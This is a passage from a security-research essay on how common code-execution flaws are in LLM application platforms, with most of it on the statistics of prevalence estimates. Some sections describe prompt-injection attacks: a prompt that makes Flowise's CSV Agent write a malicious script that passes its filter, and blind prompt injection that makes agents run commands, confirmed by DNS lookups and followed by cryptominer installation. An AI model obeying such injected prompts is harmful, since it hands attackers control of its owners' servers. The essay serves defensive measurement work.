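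CrowdSec also acknowledges that it counts attempts and can't confirm that any succeeded. Some attempts can't succeed, such as one described in Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, where the attacker targeted LiteLLM, which runs on Python, with an attack that works only on JavaScript software. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests in April and May 2026 that each guessed an administrator key and carried Python code. Some of that code only checked whether it could run, and some tried to escape LiteLLM's restrictions.

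Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw depend on when monitoring begins. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* found attackers exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. CrowdSec first saw an attempt to steal Langflow's signing key five months after the advisory, but it had released its detection rule only 16 days before that sighting and could have missed earlier attempts.

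Attackers now also use AI agents for this work. Amazon's decoys caught a campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, to hunt for API keys on LiteLLM and on Dify, another platform for building LLM applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that this evidence comes from decoys and that little is known about victims. Zenity describes attackers using other people's exposed AI services to run agents that attack third parties. In such cases attackers use the language model as a tool, and the flaw that lets them in may still be a missing login.

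### Attacks that do go through the model

Some flaws in the same products are model-mediated. Flowise's CSV Agent component answers questions about a table, much as the spreadsheet application does. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that an attacker could run code through it without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) describes how a prompt could make the model write a malicious Python script that passed Flowise's filter. Flowise then ran the script with Pyodide on the server, without a sandbox, rather than in the visitor's browser.

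That report's tests used Flowise 3.1.1, which is newer than the release that fixed CVE-2025-59528. A server can therefore count as patched in a scan for the older flaw and still run harmful code written by a model. Scanning for version 3.1.1 would not be enough to find such servers either, because the attack works only if the owner has built an application with the CSV Agent component, and a scan for the version number wouldn't detect that.

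One of the Langflow flaws that IBM announced in October 2026 also involves a model. Someone with a low-level account can get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit a component containing system commands. Unlike the two most severe flaws in the announcement, this flaw requires an account, so a count of public Langflow servers would overstate the number that strangers could attack this way.

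Wiz also found signs of attackers using the model to run commands on decoys with LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, a tool for connecting services. Wiz calls the method blind prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need to see the application's answer. The attacker asks the agent to run a command that makes the server look up a particular domain name. If the lookup reaches a server the attacker controls, the attacker knows the command ran. In the successful attacks Wiz describes, the attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner.

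Wiz inferred the attackers' prompts, which it did not capture, from the programs that started on the decoys and from published descriptions of similar attacks. It therefore has strong evidence that commands ran but only indirect evidence that a model issued them. Wiz gives no count of these attacks, and its decoys can't show how many real owners have put an agent with command-line access on the public internet.

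## Turning the counts into a prevalence estimate

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a particular condition. Researchers can seldom examine a whole population, so they estimate prevalence by applying an imperfect test to a sample. A source-code scan by He and colleagues flagged 1.6% of repositories, Tong Liu and colleagues broke into 31% of live applications, and Fengyu Liu and colleagues found flaws in 70% of laboratory copies. The highest rate is more than 40 times the lowest, but the three teams sampled different software and accepted different evidence.

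| | Repository scan | Live applications | Laboratory copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 75 of 4,772 (1.6%) | 16 of 51 (31%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Population | Python projects on GitHub | Public web applications | Open-source agents with a web service |
| Selection | Code contains a model client and a sink; at least 50 stars | Code calls a risky framework function, or description matches keywords | Popular projects, all with over 1,000 stars |
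| Flaws counted | Code, file, network, database and email | Code execution on the server | Code, database and server-side requests |
| Proof required | Unsafe path in the code | Command ran on the live server | Test code reached a sink, then a working exploit |
| Date | Published April 2026 | Attacks finished by October 2023 | Published 2025 |

Counting only code execution flaws changes the estimates to 1.0–1.6%, 31% and 55%, a slightly narrower range. The laboratory rate also covers only flaws that nobody had reported before. Fengyu Liu and colleagues found no new flaws in PandasAI, Vanna or Quivr, although He and colleagues list known flaws in older versions of all three.

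Most of the remaining gap probably comes from selection. For example, if 200 of 10,000 LLM applications run code that a model wrote, and 160 of those 200 have no effective protection, the prevalence is 1.6%. A researcher who looks for data analysis tools might collect 51 applications, of which 20 run code. If 80% of those 20 are also unprotected, the researcher will break into 16 of the 51, or 31%. Both rates are correct, but the second describes only the applications the researcher selected. The 10,000 and the 200 are invented, but the 51, 20 and 16 are the real counts from the live survey.

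The percentage also depends on the denominator within the live survey. The 13 vulnerable applications with readable source code are 54% of the 24 that Tong Liu's team attacked, but at most 2.9% of the 453 repositories where its search began. A source-code scanner might flag many of those repositories even if they have no public website to attack.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

A survey of 51 applications could turn up 16 vulnerable ones by luck even if the true rate were 25% or 40%. A confidence interval describes this kind of uncertainty. Wilson's method suits small samples. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, the 95% interval is:

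(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 16 of 51, this gives 0.327 ± 0.124, or about 20% to 45%. It gives 48% to 85% for 14 of 20, and 1.3% to 2.0% for 75 of 4,772. If researchers repeated a survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

That holds only if every application in the population had the same chance of selection and the applications' results are independent. Neither sample of attacked applications was random. Tong Liu's team looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, and Fengyu Liu's team picked popular ones. A larger sample collected the same way would narrow the interval but leave the rate just as biased.

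The repository scan has the narrowest interval and shows the problem most clearly. He et al. scanned every repository in their collection with at least 50 stars, so the result for that group has no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the scanner's mistakes and from extending the result to other software, and the interval accounts for neither.

When Tong Liu and colleagues collected applications from directories, they excluded those that charged for use, needed beta access or had a complicated registration. Commercial products may be more secure and are harder for strangers to reach, so the 31% may not apply to them.

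It is also hard to guess whether a popularity filter raises or lowers the rate. In the laboratory sample, all seven applications with fewer than 10,000 stars had a flaw, compared with seven of the 13 more popular ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that less popular software is safer.

Patterns in small samples often disappear as the sample grows. An April 2026 edition of *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of coding agents, noted that the two largest programs in its collection were also the two with their own cross-platform sandboxes. This pattern no longer held after more programs were added. One of them, Hermes, has about 642,000 lines of code and no operating-system sandbox of its own.

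### Which applications belong in the denominator

Thirteen of the 51 live applications were not working when the team tested them, and only 20 appeared to run code. Counting only those 20 changes the rate a great deal.

| Applications counted | RCE | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the team tested | 16 of 51 | 31% | 20% to 45% |
| Those in working order | 16 of 38 | 42% | 28% to 58% |
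| Those that appeared to run code | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

The 42% is the best of the three estimates for working applications of this type. The 80% is how often developers who let a model's code run had failed to contain it. The three figures measure different things, so neither of these corrects the 31%. A writer who picks one after seeing the results can make the same 16 applications look like a minority or a large majority.

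Even the 80% depends on how the researchers decided that an application ran code. They asked it for a hash, a decoded string and the answer to a long calculation, and counted it as running code if at least two answers were correct. Four applications passed this test but had no RCE, and they probably include the two that ran code in the visitor's browser. If so, excluding those two would raise the rate to 16 of 18 (89%).

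The denominator could also be larger than 51. The team's searches produced 65 links to working application sites and 136 directory listings, or 201 candidates. Sixteen is 8% of 201, and this is a minimum because the team never attacked most of the other candidates.

### Correcting for missed flaws and false alarms

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with screening tests, which miss some infected people and give false alarms for some healthy ones. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes a correction by Marchevsky, Rogan and Gladen. It starts from the fact that positive results come from two groups:

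observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the test flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied this correction to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. Their scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and the correction raised that to 26.5%. The scanner's recall was 82.5% on 200 hand-labelled skills. These figures imply that it also flagged about 6% of sound skills, so the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. The 26.5% includes problems as mild as failing to specify the version of a software library, so it is not a rate of RCE.

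For the repository scan, the simplest correction is to assume that the 75 projects contain no false alarms. The false-alarm rate is then zero, so the formula only divides by recall, and 75 ÷ 0.771 is about 97 projects, or 2.0% of 4,772. The estimate can also start from the scanner's raw output, which flagged 114 repositories (2.4%). Of these, 36 were false alarms, about 0.8% of the sound repositories. With those figures, the formula gives 2.1%.

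But the recall figure is uncertain, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 2.6%. The known flaws in the test set used to measure recall may also be easier than average for a tool to find, since about half came from studies of earlier tools. The scanner's list of model functions includes LangChain, LlamaIndex and MetaGPT, which all appear in that test set. In a project that uses an unusual library, the scanner might not recognise the model's reply.

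The many LangChain flaws in the test set don't seem to have inflated the result. The scanner found 14 of the 19 flaws in LangChain and LlamaIndex (74%) and 13 of the 16 elsewhere (81%). Recall per flaw could even understate recall per project, since the scanner only has to find one flaw to flag a project that has two. The correction formula assumes that the test's error rates are constant across all cases, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges about its own use of it. Nobody has checked this assumption for the 4,772 repositories.

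Still, missed flaws can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the scan and the live attacks. If 31% of the repositories were vulnerable, that would be about 1,500 repositories, and the scanner would have found only 5% of them. It found 77% of known flaws, and although it may do much worse on unfamiliar code, a drop to 5% is hard to believe.

Reviewing a random sample of the repositories that the scanner did not flag would be a direct check, and more useful than another test on well-known flaws. If experts examined 300 of the 4,697 and found no flaws, the true share of unflagged repositories with flaws would probably be below 1%. That would mean the scanner missed fewer than about 47 repositories, and total prevalence would be below 2.6%. If the experts found flaws in 15 of the 300, the estimate would rise to about 6.5%.

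False positives need just as much attention when a condition is rare. In April 2020, researchers tested residents of Santa Clara county in California for COVID-19 antibodies, and 1.5% were positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives a prevalence interval of 1.11% to 1.97% if the test's errors are ignored. But the test had given false positives for 3 of 371 people known to be negative, or 0.8%, so errors at that rate could have produced about half of the positives in the survey. Allowing for the test's errors widened the interval to 0.20%–3.50%. The study team then added results from 2,953 more known negatives to measure the false-positive rate better.

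A scanner that flags 1% or 2% of software is in the same position. Anyone who uses its raw output needs to know its false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, which requires testing it on thousands of sound projects. If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, and readers learn almost nothing from the survey.

### Running code and leaving it unprotected

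Splitting prevalence into two parts shows more clearly what is missing:

prevalence = share that run model output × share of those left unprotected

For the live survey, this is 20/51 × 16/20, or 39% × 80% = 31%. The first share depends heavily on how the team searched, so it can't be applied to LLM applications in general. The second is more likely to apply elsewhere, at least to small web applications in 2023.

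*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on both shares for open-source agents. It covers 157 projects with at least 100 stars. In 148 of them (94%), commands that the model selects can change the host machine. Of those 148, 103 have some form of sandboxing or isolation and 45 (30%) have none.

The 94% is high partly because the study included only projects that let the model act on something, such as tools, files or a browser, which ruled out chatbots that only answer questions. The 30% could understate the share of unprotected software, because Dai and colleagues recorded whether a sandbox was present, not whether it worked or covered every route to a command. It could also overstate that share, because an agent without a sandbox may not have a flaw if only its owner can give it instructions. Many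 agents also ask for permission before acting. The researchers found approval or authorisation controls in 137 of the 148.

The laboratory attacks are mostly useful for estimating the second share. All 20 applications were agents with tools, and 11 let an attacker run code. The repository scan can't be used to calculate the first share, because He and colleagues don't report how many projects had a model client but no sink.

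That leaves the first share almost unknown for ordinary LLM applications. This table multiplies three guesses for it by the three available figures for the second:

| Share that run model output (guess) | 30% unprotected | 55% unprotected | 80% unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4% |
| 20% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 40% | 12% | 22% | 32% |

The estimates range from 1.5% to 32%, and more of that range comes from the guesses than from the measurements. A cheap survey that only counted how many LLM applications run model-generated code would therefore improve the estimate more than further attacks on applications known to run it.

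Both shares have to describe the same population. Multiplying the 94% from the 2026 agents by the 80% from the 2023 web applications would give 75%, which would not be a valid estimate for either group.

### Counting users instead of applications

Counting each application once gives a student's abandoned demonstration the same weight as a product with a million users. Weighting each application by its number of users would better measure the risk to the public, but few of these studies have user numbers.

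GitHub stars are a poor substitute for user counts, but they show how much weighting can matter. Of the 20 laboratory applications, 11 (55%) have code execution flaws, and those 11 have 62% of the stars. AutoGPT has a third of all the stars in the sample, and without it the flawed applications' share falls to 44%. One application can move a weighted rate by 18 points, so a survey that weights by users needs especially reliable results for the largest products.

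Even accurate user counts would not show how many people a flaw could affect. A flaw in an internal tool with ten users may expose a company's whole customer database, and the user count does not include those customers.

### Flaws that applications share

Applications built on the same framework can share a flaw, which breaks the assumption that their results are independent. The six functions that guided Tong Liu's search belong to only three frameworks, and a single CVE entry covers three of the six. A test that succeeds on one application using such a function is more likely to succeed on the next.

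If groups contain m cases each and results within a group have a correlation of r, a sample of n gives about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases. Suppose the 51 applications were split among three frameworks, 17 in each, and r was 0.1. The sample would then be equivalent to about 20 independent applications, and the interval around 31% would widen from 20–45% to roughly 15–53%. The real correlation is unknown, and many of the 27 applications without public source code may not use a framework.

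*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compares reviews of scientific papers, where comments on the same paper tend to resemble one another. To calculate an interval that accounts for this resemblance, the researchers drew whole papers at random instead of individual comparisons, recalculated the rate, and repeated the process 10,000 times. A software survey could draw whole frameworks in the same way, but three frameworks would be too few to give a trustworthy interval.

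Shared code also makes prevalence change abruptly. If a framework's developers disable a dangerous feature by default, many applications may become safe at their next update.

### How quickly the results age

The live survey began to go out of date as soon as the researchers reported their findings. If every owner who replied had fixed the flaw and the seven who did not reply had not, seven of the 51 applications (14%) would still have been open to attack. The real figure could be higher if some owners replied without fixing the flaw, or lower if some who did not reply shut their applications down.

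Prevalence may have risen or fallen since 2023. Newer models may refuse more attacks, and developers can rent a sandbox instead of building one. But agents that run commands are now common, so a larger share of applications may run a model's output.

Sandboxing also varies among well-known products of the same type. In July 2026, according to *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a dedicated sandbox component, while Claude Code had a sandbox that users could switch on. Aider and OpenClaw had none. Hermes could run commands in a container, on a remote machine or directly on the user's computer, so its isolation depended on which option was used.

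Tests also become less reliable as models improve. In 2023, a correct answer to a long calculation was fair evidence that an application had run code. A 2026 model could probably do the arithmetic and decode the string without running code, although the hash would still be a valid test. The original rule requires only two correct answers out of three, so a repeat of the survey under that rule could count applications as running code when they don't.

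### A survey that could give a rate

In a better survey, the researchers would first define the population in writing, such as every LLM application listed in four named directories on a certain date, and save the full list before removing anything. Yi Liu and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills, 17.3% of their initial collection, because the repositories had disappeared. They point out that malicious skills were probably more likely to disappear, so the remaining skills may look safer than the original collection.

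The researchers would then choose applications at random. To estimate a prevalence of about 2% to within one percentage point, they would need roughly 750 applications. With only 51, they would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable applications.

Attacking 750 applications by hand would take a long time, but most of them probably don't run code. The team could first give each one a harmless calculation that requires code, then attack those that pass. This would measure both parts of the prevalence formula in the same population. The team should also attack a random sample of those that fail, since an application may refuse to do calculations but still have a dangerous function elsewhere.

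Consent is the hardest part. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 owners, 300 agree, and 30 of those have a vulnerable application. The rate among volunteers is 10%. If none of the other 700 applications were vulnerable, the overall rate would be 3%, and if all of them were, it would be 73%. The true rate is unlikely to be near either extreme, but researchers can't determine it from the volunteers alone. They could narrow the range by comparing volunteers with refusers on public details such as the application's age and framework. A directory could also ask owners for permission when they first list an application, which would probably bring in more of them than an unexpected email from a security team.

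Before the first attack, the team should write down what counts as success. The application's reply is a poor guide to whether an attack worked. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) compares what coding agents wrote with what happened in their sandboxes. In one group of tests, the agents refused 44% of requests, but the sandbox evidence matched the unsafe operation in 74%. In another group, the figures were 28% and 54%. Someone who read only the replies would have underestimated the risk. For a prevalence survey, the definition of success should also specify which machine has to run the command and what the attacker must be able to reach from it.

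The number of attempts also needs to be fixed, because a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. If an attack works 20% of the time, five independent attempts will miss the flaw in about a third of vulnerable applications, and 14 attempts will miss it in about 4%. In the laboratory study, Fengyu Liu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. That makes results easier to reproduce, but a live application may use a different setting.

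*Beyond the Payload* (2026) is a useful model for varying the conditions. It tests the coding agent Codex with 48 combinations of task, wording and added instructions, and runs each combination 40 times across 20 repositories and two ways of planting the attack, for 1,920 runs. The researchers chose this variety over repeating identical runs, so the experiment provides less evidence about how often the same attack succeeds on a second try. All the runs also reuse the same 20 repositories, and the number of runs can't make up for having so few independent targets.

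Finally, the team would retest the same applications, perhaps six months after reporting the flaws, and test a new random sample at the same time. Dai and colleagues recorded the exact version of each project they examined, which makes this comparison possible for source code. For live applications, the survey would have to record the model, the settings and the date. If the rate fell in the original group but not in the new sample, that would probably mean the owners who received reports had fixed their applications while other developers were still making the same mistake.
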